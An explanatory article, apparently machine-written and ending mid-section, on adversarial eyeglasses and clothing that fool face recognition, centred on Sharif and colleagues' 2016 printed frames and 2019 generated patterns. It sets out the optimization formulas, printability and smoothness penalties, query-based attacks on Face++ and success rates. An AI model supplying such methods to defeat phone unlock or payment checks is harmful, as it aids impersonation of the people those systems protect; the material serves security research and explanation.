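# Adversarial clothing and 3D-printed adversarial eyeglasses against face recognition

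## What does a wearable attack on face recognition try to change?

Adversarial eyeglasses and clothing carry patterns computed to make a computer-vision system misidentify the wearer or fail to detect them. The best-known early example is *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), which described printed eyeglass frames that made face recognition software mistake the wearer for someone else.

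Face recognition software finds a face in an image and decides whose it is, or whether it matches a stored face. Phones use it to unlock, banks to approve payments, and police to search custody photographs. A thief may want to fool it to get into another person's phone, while a shopper may want to keep a shop from learning her name. Most adversarial patterned clothing is designed to fool a different kind of software, the person detector, which marks where people are in an image without identifying them.

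### From photograph to match

Suppose a camera photographs a woman called Alice. A face detector first marks a box around her face. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, give RetinaFace as a typical detector. The software then aligns the face by locating a few landmarks on it and using them to bring it into a standard position and size. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, used five facial points and cropped each face to 112 by 112 pixels.

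A neural network then turns the square into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets the software compare two faces by distance or angle. ArcFace produces 512 numbers per face. Its training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and embeddings of different people further apart, so that the angle between two embeddings measures how alike the faces are. Finally, the software compares Alice's new embedding with a stored one and reports a match if the two are close enough to meet a threshold.

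Details vary between systems. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, only shifted and scaled a tight crop of the face, and their network turned it into an embedding of 128 numbers. They compared faces by the squared distance between embeddings, which runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. A threshold of 1.1 correctly separated matching from non-matching faces in the few pairs they used as an illustration.

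Alice can't change the stored photograph, the network or the threshold, only what is in front of the camera. A pattern on her glasses has to either alter the pixels in the crop so that the network produces a different embedding, or alter the camera image so that the detector never produces a crop.

### Who is in the system, and how close is close enough?

Some systems have no stored embeddings. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes closed-set systems, which choose among people seen in training, from open-set systems, which compare embeddings of people not seen in training. A closed-set network ends in a classification layer that gives each known person a probability, and the system picks the person with the highest one. Sharif and colleagues attacked three closed-set networks, one trained to recognize 2,622 celebrities and two smaller ones trained to recognize 10 and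 143 people. An open-set system such as ArcFace also has a classification layer during training, but Deng and colleagues discard it afterwards and keep only the part that produces embeddings. *SphereFace* describes the open-set case as harder and closer to practice, which is a reason for some caution about attack results from a ten-person classifier.

An open-set system can do one-to-one verification or one-to-many identification. Verification compares a face with a single stored photograph, as a phone does when it unlocks. Identification searches a gallery of stored faces for the best match, which Liu and colleagues point out amounts to verification repeated for every person in the gallery. Each added comparison raises the chance of a mistake, and *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives a formula for this. If a single comparison wrongly matches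 two strangers with probability FMR, then a search through $N$ faces returns at least one wrong match with probability $1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$. With an error rate of one in a million per comparison and 180,000 stored faces, that comes to about 16%. The formula does not fit every product, because NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and that some of them hold the rate of wrong matches steady as the gallery grows.

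The operator's main control over such errors is the threshold. A strict one causes false rejections, in which the system fails to match two pictures of the same person, and a lenient one causes false acceptances, in which it matches two different people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) contains unusually clear figures, for the software then in use in the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory searched for photographs of 401 volunteers among roughly 180,000 reference images, with these results:

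| Threshold | Person in the database: correct match missed | Person not in the database: wrong match returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

At the strictest setting, the software missed about 8% of people who weren't trying to fool it. So when a camera fails to recognise someone wearing patterned glasses, the glasses may not be the reason. Strict settings can make a weaker system miss far more people. Sharif and colleagues found that their 143-person network, at a threshold of 0.90, accepted 92% of genuine users and 0.4% of impostors who made no special effort. A threshold strict enough to reject all of those impostors accepted only 41% of genuine users.

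### How a gradient finds the pixels that matter

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a network gets it wrong. According to Sharif and colleagues, earlier work by Szegedy and others showed that changes invisible to a person could make an image classifier give whatever answer the attacker chose.

Finding such changes by trial and error would be hopeless, because a crop of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values each contains 37,632 numbers. The attacker borrows a tool from training instead. When engineers train a network, they measure its error as a single number and calculate how that number would change if each weight in the network rose slightly. The resulting list of slopes is the gradient, and training moves the weights downhill along it. An attacker runs the same calculation with the weights frozen and the pixels free to move. The gradient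 then gives, for every pixel, the direction and strength of its effect on the error. One step of the attack is

$$r \leftarrow r - \alpha \, \nabla_r L\big(f(x+r),\, t\big)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $r$ the change added to it, $f$ the network, $t$ the person the attacker wants to resemble, $L$ the error measured against $t$, and $\alpha$ a small step size. Each step changes the pixels slightly to move the network's output towards $t$. Sharif and colleagues repeated this step up to 300 times. The procedure usually finds a change that is good enough, though it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

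Two small adjustments cover most attacks on faces. To avoid recognition, the attacker replaces $t$ with her own identity and maximizes $L$ instead of minimizing it. Against an open-set system, $L$ becomes the distance between two embeddings, as *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes. The paper also multiplies the change by a mask of ones and zeros, so that the attack alters only the pixels on a pair of glasses, a sticker or a face mask.

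It is less clear why networks are so easy to fool. One explanation that Sharif and colleagues cite is that each unit in a network adds up its inputs, so thousands of slight changes in the same direction accumulate into a large one.

### Dodging, impersonation and staying undetected

An attacker can attempt either dodging (being recognised as anyone but herself, or as no one) or impersonation (being recognised as one chosen other person). Dodging is usually easier, and a toy example shows why.

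Suppose each embedding has three numbers whose squares add up to one, so every face is a point on a sphere. The similarity of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which here means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Alice's stored embedding is (1, 0, 0), Bob's is (0, 1, 0), and the threshold is 0.8. An ordinary new photograph of Alice gives the embedding (0.96, 0.28, 0). Its similarity is 0.96 to Alice's and 0.28 to Bob's, so the system recognises her.

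To dodge, Alice needs glasses that bring the first number below 0.8. The other two numbers don't matter, so (0.7, 0.5, 0.51) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) both work. To impersonate Bob, she has to raise the second number to at least 0.8. Because the squares add up to one, that forces the first number down to 0.6 or less, so in this example every successful impersonation is also a dodge. The shortest dodge turns her embedding by about 21 degrees, and the shortest impersonation by about 37. Alice's and Bob's regions each cover a tenth of the sphere, so an impersonation has to land in Bob's tenth, while a dodge can land anywhere in the nine tenths outside Alice's region, including Bob's. With 512 numbers instead of three, Bob's region would be a vanishingly small share of the whole.

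Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. If the operator raises it from 0.8 to 0.9, the impersonator's turn grows to about 48 degrees and the dodger's shrinks to about 10. A bank that wants to keep out impostors may not mind that dodging becomes easier.

Measurements on real networks agree with the toy version. Tong and colleagues pasted glasses with computed patterns into photographs and tested them on closed-set systems built to recognize 100 people. When the attacker had full knowledge of the largest ArcFace network, dodging succeeded in 98% of cases and impersonation in 58%.

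Dodging gets harder when a search has no match threshold. A police search can return the best matches for officers to look through, a mode listed as "investigation" in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019). In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 such searches, and the laboratory assumed a list of up to 200 candidates. To stay off a list that long, Alice would need 200 other pictures to match her better than her own does.

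A more radical option is to avoid detection, so that no crop ever reaches the recognition network. Sharif and colleagues argue that a person who seeks privacy may not want someone else to be blamed in her place, and that at an airport checkpoint a wrong name might attract more attention than a missing face. They tested the idea on digital images against Viola–Jones, then the dominant face detector. Altering pixels on the face defeated the detector for 19 of 20 photographs, but the changes were visible. When they first added items such as a blond wig, a winter hat and eye blacks to the picture, they succeeded with all 20 and needed much smaller changes. They left the question of whether a worn version would work to later research. A police search can sometimes continue even when no face is detected. The software in the National Physical Laboratory's study, for example, lets an operator mark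 the eyes by hand and run the search again.

People tried to hide from face detectors before anyone computed patterns for the purpose. The artist Adam Harvey designed make-up and hair styles against the Viola–Jones detector by observing how it worked. Yamada and colleagues built glasses that spoil the image of the face by emitting near-infrared light, which camera sensors pick up but people cannot see. Feng and Prabhakaran targeted recognition rather than detection. They divided the face into seven parts and worked out which departed most from the average, so that a make-up artist would know what to cover. Sharif and colleagues, who review all three, object that bystanders would notice Harvey's designs and Yamada's glasses, and that Feng and Prabhakaran never set out to be inconspicuous. The recognition systems that Feng and Prabhakaran targeted were also well behind the state of the art.

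### What the attacker knows

Calculating the gradient requires the network's structure and weights. An attack with access to them is called white-box, and one without is called black-box. Black-box attackers can work around the missing gradient in two ways.

An attacker can send the system many queries and learn from the answers. Sharif and colleagues did this to Face++, a commercial service that returned the three likeliest names with a confidence score for each. They started with 25 randomly coloured pairs of digital glasses and used a search algorithm to adjust the colours to raise the target's score. All four impersonations they attempted worked, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. The service allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so the limit did not hinder the attack. However, they had trained the service on only ten people, and nobody wore the glasses.

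The other way relies on transfer, which means that a pattern computed on one network also works against another. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute network, computes the pattern on it, and hopes the target makes the same mistake. This suits a wearer who gets no practice attempts, such as someone walking past a street camera, but the pattern can be much less effective against the target than against the substitute. In tests by Tong and colleagues, simulated glasses dodged a closed-set network called VGGFace 99% of the time when the attacker had full access to it. When the attacker knew neither its structure nor its training data, dodging succeeded 23% of the time and impersonation 1%.

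### Pasted in or worn

Many published success rates come from simulated attacks, in which researchers paste the pattern into a digital image instead of making the glasses. In a physical attack, somebody prints the pattern, wears it and stands in front of a camera. Papers obscure this difference by calling simulated attacks "physically realizable". Tong and colleagues explain what they mean by the term and defend simulation because it is faster. They add that a simulated attacker works under fewer constraints than a real one, so a system should resist worn patterns at least as well as pasted ones. A simulated success rate is therefore closer to an upper limit on a wearer's success than to a prediction of it.

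The success rate is the share of images or video frames in which the attacker reached the goal. For dodging, Tong and colleagues calculate it as one minus the system's accuracy, so any mistakes the system would have made anyway count as successes for the attack.

A worn pattern works less well than one pasted into an image digitally because the printer and the camera both alter it. Wei and colleagues list lens distortion, sensor noise, colour correction and compression among the camera's effects. They report that early patches, which were not designed for these effects, lost much of their success after realistic capture. Sharif and colleagues measured the error from printing. When they let the attack alter the whole face digitally, it succeeded every time with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than thirteen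 times as much, which would obscure such small changes. A wearable pattern therefore has to make strong changes in a small area.

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides physical tests into laboratory tests, in which researchers control the light, distance and camera position, and tests on working phones and apps in uncontrolled surroundings. It cites 26 laboratory studies and four on working devices.

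## How were the first adversarial eyeglasses made, and how well did they work?

Sharif and colleagues published their eyeglass attack in October 2016, at a computer security conference in Vienna. Wei and colleagues treat it as the founding work on physical attacks against face recognition. Sharif's team set two requirements that they said no earlier attack had met together. The pattern had to keep working after a printer and a camera had altered it, and it had to be inconspicuous to people in the room and to anyone watching the camera feed. If nobody suspects the wearer, the wearer can also say that the software made a mistake.

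Glasses suited both requirements because they are cheap to make and commonly worn, and strong colours don't look badly out of place on such a small area.

### Networks that knew the wearers

The team had full access to the networks they attacked. The largest, which had 39 layers and was trained to recognize 2,622 celebrities, was unsuitable for testing worn glasses because it had not been trained on the researchers' faces. It would have misidentified them even without the glasses, so every attempt at dodging would have appeared to succeed.

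They therefore built two smaller networks by transfer learning, reusing most of a trained network for a related task. They copied the first 37 layers of the celebrity network, added new final layers, and trained only those, with about 40 photographs per person. One network learned to recognize ten people (five researchers and five celebrities), and the other learned 143 (the first three authors and 140 celebrities). On photographs kept out of training, the two networks named the right person 97.43% and 96.75% of the time, respectively. Because all three networks share most of their layers, fooling all of them is weaker evidence than fooling three separately trained networks would be.

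### One pattern for many photographs

An attack on a single photograph needs only one measure of error. The team used a standard one from network training:

$$\ell(x,c) = -\log\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the network's output for person $c$ given photograph $x$. The loss $\ell(x,c)$ is low when the network scores $c$ higher than other people and high when it scores somebody else higher. As before, $r$ is the change added to the photograph and $t$ is the target, so an impersonator minimizes $\ell(x+r,t)$.

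A pattern computed this way fits one photograph, and no two photographs of a face are the same. The wearer's expression and the angle of her head shift slightly, and every pixel shifts with them. So the team photographed each wearer 30 to 50 times without glasses and searched for a single pattern that worked on the whole set $X$, by adding up the errors:

$$\min_r \sum_{x\in X} \ell(x+r,t)$$

Glasses also slip, so the program varied their position as it calculated the pattern. It began with frames in one solid colour, such as yellow, drawn onto the photographs. At every step, it randomly moved the frames by up to three pixels horizontally or vertically and rotated them by up to four degrees before adjusting the colours. A pattern that worked only in one exact position would do badly. The movements were all in the flat plane of the image, so they imitate crooked glasses better than a turned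 head, which would also change the apparent shape of the frames.

### Smooth colours

Left to itself, the calculation tends to produce something like coloured static, with neighbouring pixels of very different colours. Static looks odd on a pair of glasses, and a camera is unlikely to record such abrupt differences accurately. The team discouraged it with a penalty called total variation, which measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours:

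$$TV(r)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2+(r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A pixel with a brightness of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum if the pixels below it and to its right also have a brightness of 0.5. If their brightnesses are 0.8 and 0.9, it adds $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$. Minimizing the sum favours broad patches of colour that change gradually.

### Colours that a printer can produce

A screen can show colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To find out what their own printer could do, the team printed a palette sampled evenly from the range of digital colours and photographed it. This gave them more than 10,000 distinct printable colours, too many to compare with every pixel at every step, so they reduced the list to 30 representative ones. The non-printability score of a pixel $\hat p$ is the product of its distances from all the colours $p$ in that list $P$:

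$$NPS(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

The score of a whole pattern is the sum over its pixels.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a printer has only three colours, written as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1: a dull red (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), a grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and a blue (0.1, 0.2, 0.6). Suppose also that the best pixel colour for the attack is bright red, (1.0, 0.1, 0.1). Its straight-line distances from the three printable colours are 0.30, 0.75 and 1.03, and multiplying them gives a score of about 0.23. If the pixel moves to (0.75, 0.1, 0.1), the distances become 0.05, 0.62 and 0.83, and the score falls to about 0.026. At exactly the dull red, one distance is zero, so the score is zero. A pixel therefore only has to be near any one printable colour to score low.

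Multiplying the distances can make the score tiny when the list of printable colours is long. If a pixel lay 0.6 away from each of 30 colours, its score would be 0.6 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.0000002, a negligible penalty for a colour the printer can't produce. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, instead used the distance to the nearest printable colour, which doesn't shrink just because the list is longer. For the bright red pixel above, that distance would be 0.30.

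A printer may print the wrong colour even when it can produce the right one. The team dealt with this separately, by recording which colour came out for each colour they requested. If a request for a certain red came out too dark, and a request for a brighter red came out as the red they wanted, they sent the brighter one to the printer. They applied this colour map to the finished pattern, after using the score to keep the pattern within the printer's range.

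The 30 colours used in the 2016 score came from the team's own printed palette. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) wrongly describes the score as relying on a fixed reference palette rather than on a measurement of the printer.

It is less certain how much the non-printability score contributed. The 2016 paper doesn't compare results with and without it, and later findings are mixed. Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, kept total variation for their printed hat sticker but dropped the score because it made no difference in their experiments. Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019), in *On adversarial patches*, avoided most of the colour problem by printing in shades of grey. But Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, analysed photographs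 of people wearing printed patterns and found that hard-to-print colours made the patterns less likely to fool a network. With the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the odds of success at the unprintable end were about a third of those at the printable end, other things being equal.

These results are compatible, because badly reproduced colours may spoil an attack even if this particular penalty isn't needed to avoid them. A limited palette isn't always a handicap, either. In simulated tests of decals meant to hide vehicles from aerial cameras, Shrestha and colleagues found that restricting the pattern to their printer's measured colours helped against some networks and hurt against others.

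### The whole calculation

Put together, the attacker solves

$$\min_r\;\Big(\sum_{x\in X}\ell(x+r,t)\Big)+\kappa_1\,TV(r)+\kappa_2\,NPS(r)$$

The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set the weight given to smoothness and printability relative to fooling the network. Sharif and colleagues used 0.15 and 0.25, which worked, but they had too little computing time to try many other values. With about 30 photographs, one step took 53 seconds on a MacBook Pro, and the full 300 steps took up to 4.4 hours. The attack required access to the network's weights but no special hardware.

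### Printed on paper

The team printed the front of the frames on glossy photo paper with an ordinary Epson inkjet printer, cut it out, and attached it to a real pair of glasses. The printing cost about $0.22 per pair. The design resembled the thick frames that opticians sell as "geek" glasses and covered about 6.5% of the face image, or roughly 3,300 pixels in a 224-by-224-pixel image.

These glasses were not 3D-printed, although many accounts say they were. The Next Web's *Facial recognition still can’t beat a 22 cent pair of sunglasses* (2016) made this mistake within days of the original paper's publication, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), an academic survey, repeated it. The mistake may come partly from the original paper, which mentions 3D printing as one possible way to make such frames. The same group did use 3D-printed frames in their 2019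 work, but the pattern was still on paper.

The colours on the glasses were calculated, starting from a plain frame, and nothing was copied from the target's face. Schneier (2016), in *Fooling Facial Recognition Systems*, wrongly wrote that the glasses carried "elements of other people's faces". Such a calculation can still produce shapes that resemble facial features. Komkov and Petiushko thought they saw raised eyebrows in the patterns on their hat stickers.

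### Results on digital images

Before printing anything, the team pasted patterns into existing photographs. They tested the attack with three photographs of each person, using 20 randomly chosen people for each of the two larger networks and all ten people for the smallest.

| Area changed | Goal | Network | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | Dodging | 2,622 people | 100% |
| Whole face | Impersonation | 2,622 people | 100% |
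| Glasses | Dodging | 2,622 people | 100% |
| Glasses | Dodging | 10 people | 100% |
| Glasses | Dodging | 143 people | 100% |
| Glasses | Impersonation | 2,622 people | 91.67% |
| Glasses | Impersonation | 10 people | 100% |
| Glasses | Impersonation | 143 people | 100% |

The attacks failed only when people tried to impersonate someone on the largest network, where they succeeded on 55 of 60 photographs (91.67%). The team suspected that, because this network covered so many celebrities, other people's faces sometimes lie "between" the attacker and the target, so the pattern has to move the image past several wrong identities to reach the right one.

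The near-perfect scores on digital images show that changing 6.5% of the image is enough to control these networks' answers, provided that the attacker controls those pixels exactly. The scores are weak evidence of how well paper glasses work.

### Results with the glasses on

For the physical test, Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer, the paper's first three authors, wore the glasses. They stood at a fixed distance from a Canon camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression, and moved their heads slightly. Each wearer made one dodging attempt and one impersonation attempt against each of the two smaller networks. Each attempt used a new pair of glasses and a new session of 30 to 50 photographs. The team chose the impersonation targets at random.

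Without glasses, the networks recognised all three wearers in every photograph. The table shows the results with glasses. Where it lists a threshold, an attempt counted only if the network assigned the target a probability above 0.85 (ten-person network) or 0.90 (143-person network).

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation, no threshold | Impersonation, with threshold | Mean probability given to target |
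|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% | 0.78 |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% | 0.75 |
| 10 people | Sharif (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

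Dodging worked for every wearer. The network's average probability for the wearer's true identity fell to 0.03 or less in five of the six attempts, and to 0.35 in the sixth, Sharif's against the ten-person network. The team gave no separate dodging figures with a threshold, but a threshold could only have made dodging easier.

Impersonation worked much less consistently. Bauer, a white man of 41, passed as John Malkovich in every photograph and as the actress Milla Jovovich in most of them. Bhagavatula, a South Asian woman of 24, passed as Colin Powell, then 79, in about one photograph out of six, and Sharif did no better as Clive Owen. Age and sex don't explain the pattern, since Bauer did well as a woman. The team could only suggest that some targets are particularly hard for some people to impersonate.

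At a threshold of 0.85, the ten-person network accepted 92.31% of genuine users and rejected every impostor who made no special effort, so an operator might really choose this setting. Under thresholds like that, the two weak impersonations failed completely, and Bauer's success as Jovovich dropped by almost half. Averaged over the six attempts, impersonation succeeded in 68% of photographs without a threshold and 54% with one. The team argued that a one-in-six success rate might still be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts, but that holds only if the door has no threshold, since both weak impersonations had a success rate of zero with one.

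The 100% figures also call for caution because each comes from a few dozen similar photographs of one person wearing one pair of glasses in a single session. Photographs from the same session are not independent trials, so the evidence amounts to six dodging attempts and six impersonation attempts by three people.

### Why one wearer needed larger frames

Sharif's first pair of dodging glasses failed in every photograph against the ten-person network. The team attributed this to the training photographs, in which he was the only one of the ten people wearing glasses. The network had probably learned to associate glasses with Sharif, so wearing them made it more likely to recognize him.

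They gave him larger frames, which covered 10% of the face image, and he then dodged recognition in 80% of photographs. They acknowledged that these were easier to notice. He also needed the larger frames to try to impersonate Clive Owen, but mostly failed. Pautov and colleagues also found that frame size was crucial in their attack on a newer network, and chose a large model 16.5 centimetres wide.

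If the explanation is right, wearing any pair of glasses might have pushed Bhagavatula's photographs some way towards Sharif, her target on the same network. Part of her 88% may therefore have come from wearing glasses at all rather than from the computed pattern, a possibility the paper does not discuss.

### Would ordinary glasses have worked?

The team compared the patterned glasses only with bare faces, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the face. Testing the wearers in plain frames as well would have separated the two.

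In a 2019 paper, Sharif and colleagues pasted glasses with harmless, ordinary-looking patterns into photographs and tested them on two new networks, which were trained to recognize ten and 143 people and built in much the same way as the 2016 ones. The smaller network misidentified the wearer in 7.81% of cases and the larger in 26.87%. They identified the wearer as a specific chosen person in only 0.79% and less than 0.01% of cases, respectively.

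Ordinary frames could account for some of the dodging in 2016, especially on the 143-person network, but hardly for rates of 97% to 100%. Impersonation is more convincing evidence that the pattern caused the errors, because ordinary glasses almost never make a network mistake the wearer for a particular stranger. That reasoning is shaky only for Bhagavatula's impersonation of Sharif.

### The commercial service

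For the simulated attack on Face++, the team trained the service on the same photographs they had used for their own ten-person network. Press reports confused this test with the tests in which people wore the glasses. Identity Week's *glasses confuse face recognition*, for example, reported that the disguised researchers had tricked Face++ about 90% of the time, but that figure comes from the worn tests against the team's own networks.

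The search algorithm was particle swarm optimization, which is loosely modelled on a flock of birds. After each round of queries, each of the 25 pairs of digital glasses moves partly towards its own best colours so far and partly towards the best that any pair has found. To rank the pairs, the team used

$$\text{rank of target}\times\frac{\text{confidence in top name}}{\text{confidence in target}}$$

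Suppose that Face++ lists the target third with a confidence of 10, while the top name has 60. The result is 3 × 60/10 = 18. If new colours lift the target to second place with a confidence of 40, against 50 for the top name, the result falls to 2 × 50/40 = 2.5. It reaches 1 when the target comes first. The search had no guidance if the target was not among the three names Face++ returned. In that case, the program first tried to impersonate someone who was on the list, since the real target might appear there along the way.

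The team picked two of the four pairs of people at random and the other two for their difficulty, and ran each search three times. The number of queries depended heavily on the pair.

| Person in the photograph | Target | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clive Owen | Bauer | 109 |
| Drew Barrymore | Bhagavatula | 134 |
| Another researcher | Sharif | 25 |
| The same researcher | Clive Owen | 59 |

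An average of 25 queries is exactly one round with 25 pairs of glasses, so apparently at least one of the random starting pairs was already good enough. The target was again Sharif, the only person with glasses in the training photographs. Random colours also worked immediately for dodging on several photographs, and the team did not pursue it further. The other three results are better evidence that an attacker can manipulate a system she cannot inspect.

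### Hiding from the face detector

The team's attack on the Viola–Jones face detector was largely unrelated to patterned frames. The detector examines many small windows of an image and puts each through a series of tests, starting with the simplest. A window counts as a face only if it passes every test, so an attacker needs to make it fail only one, and the team targeted the first.

Each stage of the detector adds up many yes-or-no decisions. Each decision jumps from no to yes without a useful slope, so the gradient can't show which way to change a pixel. The team replaced each jump with a smooth S-shaped curve that closely follows it, computed the changes on the smooth version, and checked them against the real detector.

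Hiding the face from the detector by altering only the face's pixels took an average change of 16.06 per pixel, summed over the three colour channels. Pasting in a wig, a hat and other accessories first, all chosen for their colour and contrast, reduced this to 3.01. The face itself still needed altering, which is hard to do to real skin, so the result shows a weakness in the detector more than a usable disguise.

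### What the experiments left open

Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that their test conditions were narrower than those a wearer would face in practice. They considered the test realistic for an indoor camera, such as one at a controlled entrance. On a street, the wearer can't control the light or her distance from the camera, and they left such cases to later work. Komkov and Petiushko made the same criticism. Pautov and colleagues objected that the glasses suited only one orientation of the head, which is slightly too strong because the wearers did move a little.

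Larger head movements made the glasses less effective. In 2019 Sharif and colleagues retested the 2016 method as a baseline for their newer one. Three of them wore the glasses while moving their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. Dodging succeeded in 67% of video frames on average and impersonation in 31%, compared with 96% and 68% in the original test. Sharif could not dodge three of the four networks at all.

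Apart from movement, the networks also differed. The team had trained the four 2019 networks on extra photographs with glasses pasted in, which made them harder to fool, and two of the four had a different design. The design does not explain the drop, because the averages were slightly lower still on the two networks that resembled those of 2016, at about 61% and 27%.

Whether such rates are good enough depends on what the wearer wants. In the lecture slides *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Bauer considers glasses that fool the software in 90% of video frames. He says they would certainly defeat a laptop's face login and certainly fail at a political protest. An impostor needs only one wrong match to get into the laptop, but a single correct match is enough to identify a protester. Bhagavatula's 97.22% means 35 photographs out of 36, so the network recognised her once even in that quiet room.

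The team's other reservation was that they had not tested whether people would notice the glasses. They believed the glasses could pass unnoticed, but said that only a study with human subjects could settle it. For the 2019 paper, they showed 301 people pictures of frames and asked whether each pattern was a real design or made by an algorithm. Participants judged real designs to be real 61% of the time, and judged printable patterns made by the 2016 method to be real 34% of the time. Unlike passers-by, the participants knew that some patterns were artificial and were looking for them. But they saw only flat pictures of frames, not a person wearing glasses with brightly blotched paper glued to them.

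## What did generated patterns and 3D-printed frames add?

The 2016 glasses looked blotchy because the calculation favoured smooth, printable colours without accounting for what real glasses look like. Sharif and colleagues first tried to fix this by holding some colour channels constant while adjusting others, and by using an evolutionary algorithm to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns. These attempts had limited success or failed completely. For their 2019 paper, they instead trained a neural network on pictures of real glasses until it could produce new patterns in the same style, then trained it further to make those patterns fool a face recognition system. They called the method adversarial generative nets.

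### Pictures of real glasses

The team ran 430 image searches for terms such as "geek" and "tortoise shell" glasses and collected 26,520 pictures. Some showed cups or vases, so they trained a classifier to keep only pictures of unworn glasses on a white background, which left 8,340. Frames of many shapes would have been hard to line up with a face, so they copied the colours and texture of each pair onto one fixed outline. The copying was partly random, so they did it twice per picture, which produced 16,680 training images.

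The researchers also changed how they dealt with printing. In 2016 they had penalised unprintable colours while computing the pattern. This time they printed a chart of all 16.8 million digital colours, photographed it to find their printer's range, and moved every colour in the training images to the nearest one within that range. The network therefore trained only on printable glasses, but the finished patterns sometimes still contained near-black or near-white areas that the printer couldn't reproduce.

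### Three networks and one weight

The method uses three networks. The generator $G$ turns a list $z$ of 25 random numbers into a 64-by-176-pixel picture of glasses, and a different list gives a different pattern. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a picture came from the real collection. The target $F$ is the face recognition network under attack, and its weights stay fixed.

Without the target, this is a generative adversarial network, a standard way of producing realistic images. Training alternates between improving the discriminator at telling real pictures from generated ones and improving the generator at producing pictures that the discriminator accepts. The team trained the two networks this way for 200 passes through the collection, until the generator produced plausible, harmless glasses. Then they added the target and trained the generator to minimize

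$$\sum_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\;-\;\kappa\sum_{z}L_F\big(x+G(z)\big)$$

The left-hand sum measures realism. If the discriminator gives a pattern a 10% chance of being real, the pattern contributes $\log 0.9$, or about −0.1. At 90%, it contributes $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3, which is better for the attacker. The right-hand sum measures deception, where $x+G(z)$ is a photograph of the wearer with the glasses pasted on. For dodging, $L_F$ is the total probability that the target network gives to everyone else minus the probability $p$ that it gives to the wearer, which equals $1-2p$ because the probabilities add up to one. $L_F$ is −0.8 when $p$ is 0.9, and rises to 0.9 when $p$ falls to 0.05. For impersonation, $L_F$ is $2p_t-1$, where $p_t$ is the probability given to the chosen person.

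The constant $\kappa$ sets the balance between realism and deception. Before applying it, the program scales the two gradients to the same length, because otherwise the longer one could dominate even with a smaller weight. Suppose the realism gradient has length 10 and weight 0.25, and the deception gradient has length 2 and weight 0.75. Their contributions would be 2.5 and 1.5, so realism would dominate. After scaling both gradients to length 2, the contributions are 0.5 and 1.5, in proportion to the weights.

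The team chose $\kappa=0.25$ after trying a range of values. The paper's formula weights deception by $\kappa$, but its algorithm weights realism by $\kappa$ and deception by $1-\kappa$. The value of 0.25 applies to the algorithm, so deception had three times the weight of realism. Training stopped once the patterns fooled the target, or after at most one pass through the collection, because longer runs produced conspicuous glasses.

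### Little advantage on digital images

The team attacked four closed-set networks. They built two on VGG, the celebrity network they had used in 2016, and two on OpenFace, a network designed for phones and other small devices. VGG has about 269 million weights, while OpenFace has 3.7 million. In each pair, one network recognized ten people and the other recognized 143.

In simulated attacks, the generated glasses dodged all four networks every time. Impersonation always worked on the ten-person networks and succeeded in 88% to 90% of attempts on the larger ones. A dodge counted only if the network assigned the wearer's true identity a probability below 0.01, and an impersonation only if it assigned the target a probability above 0.92.

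Without its smoothness and printability penalties, the 2016 method did about as well on the same tests, dodging every time and impersonating in 88% to 100% of attempts. The generator therefore adds little to the success rate of an attacker who can edit the image directly. Limiting how far each pixel could change made much more difference. With a cap of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, projected gradient descent, a widely used attack, dodged in only 37% to 85% of attempts and impersonated in 3% to 13%. Subtle colour changes are usually not enough on an area as small as a pair of frames.

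### What the team 3D-printed

The 3D-printed part was a plain frame with green dots at known positions and the same outline as the generated patterns. It had two uses.

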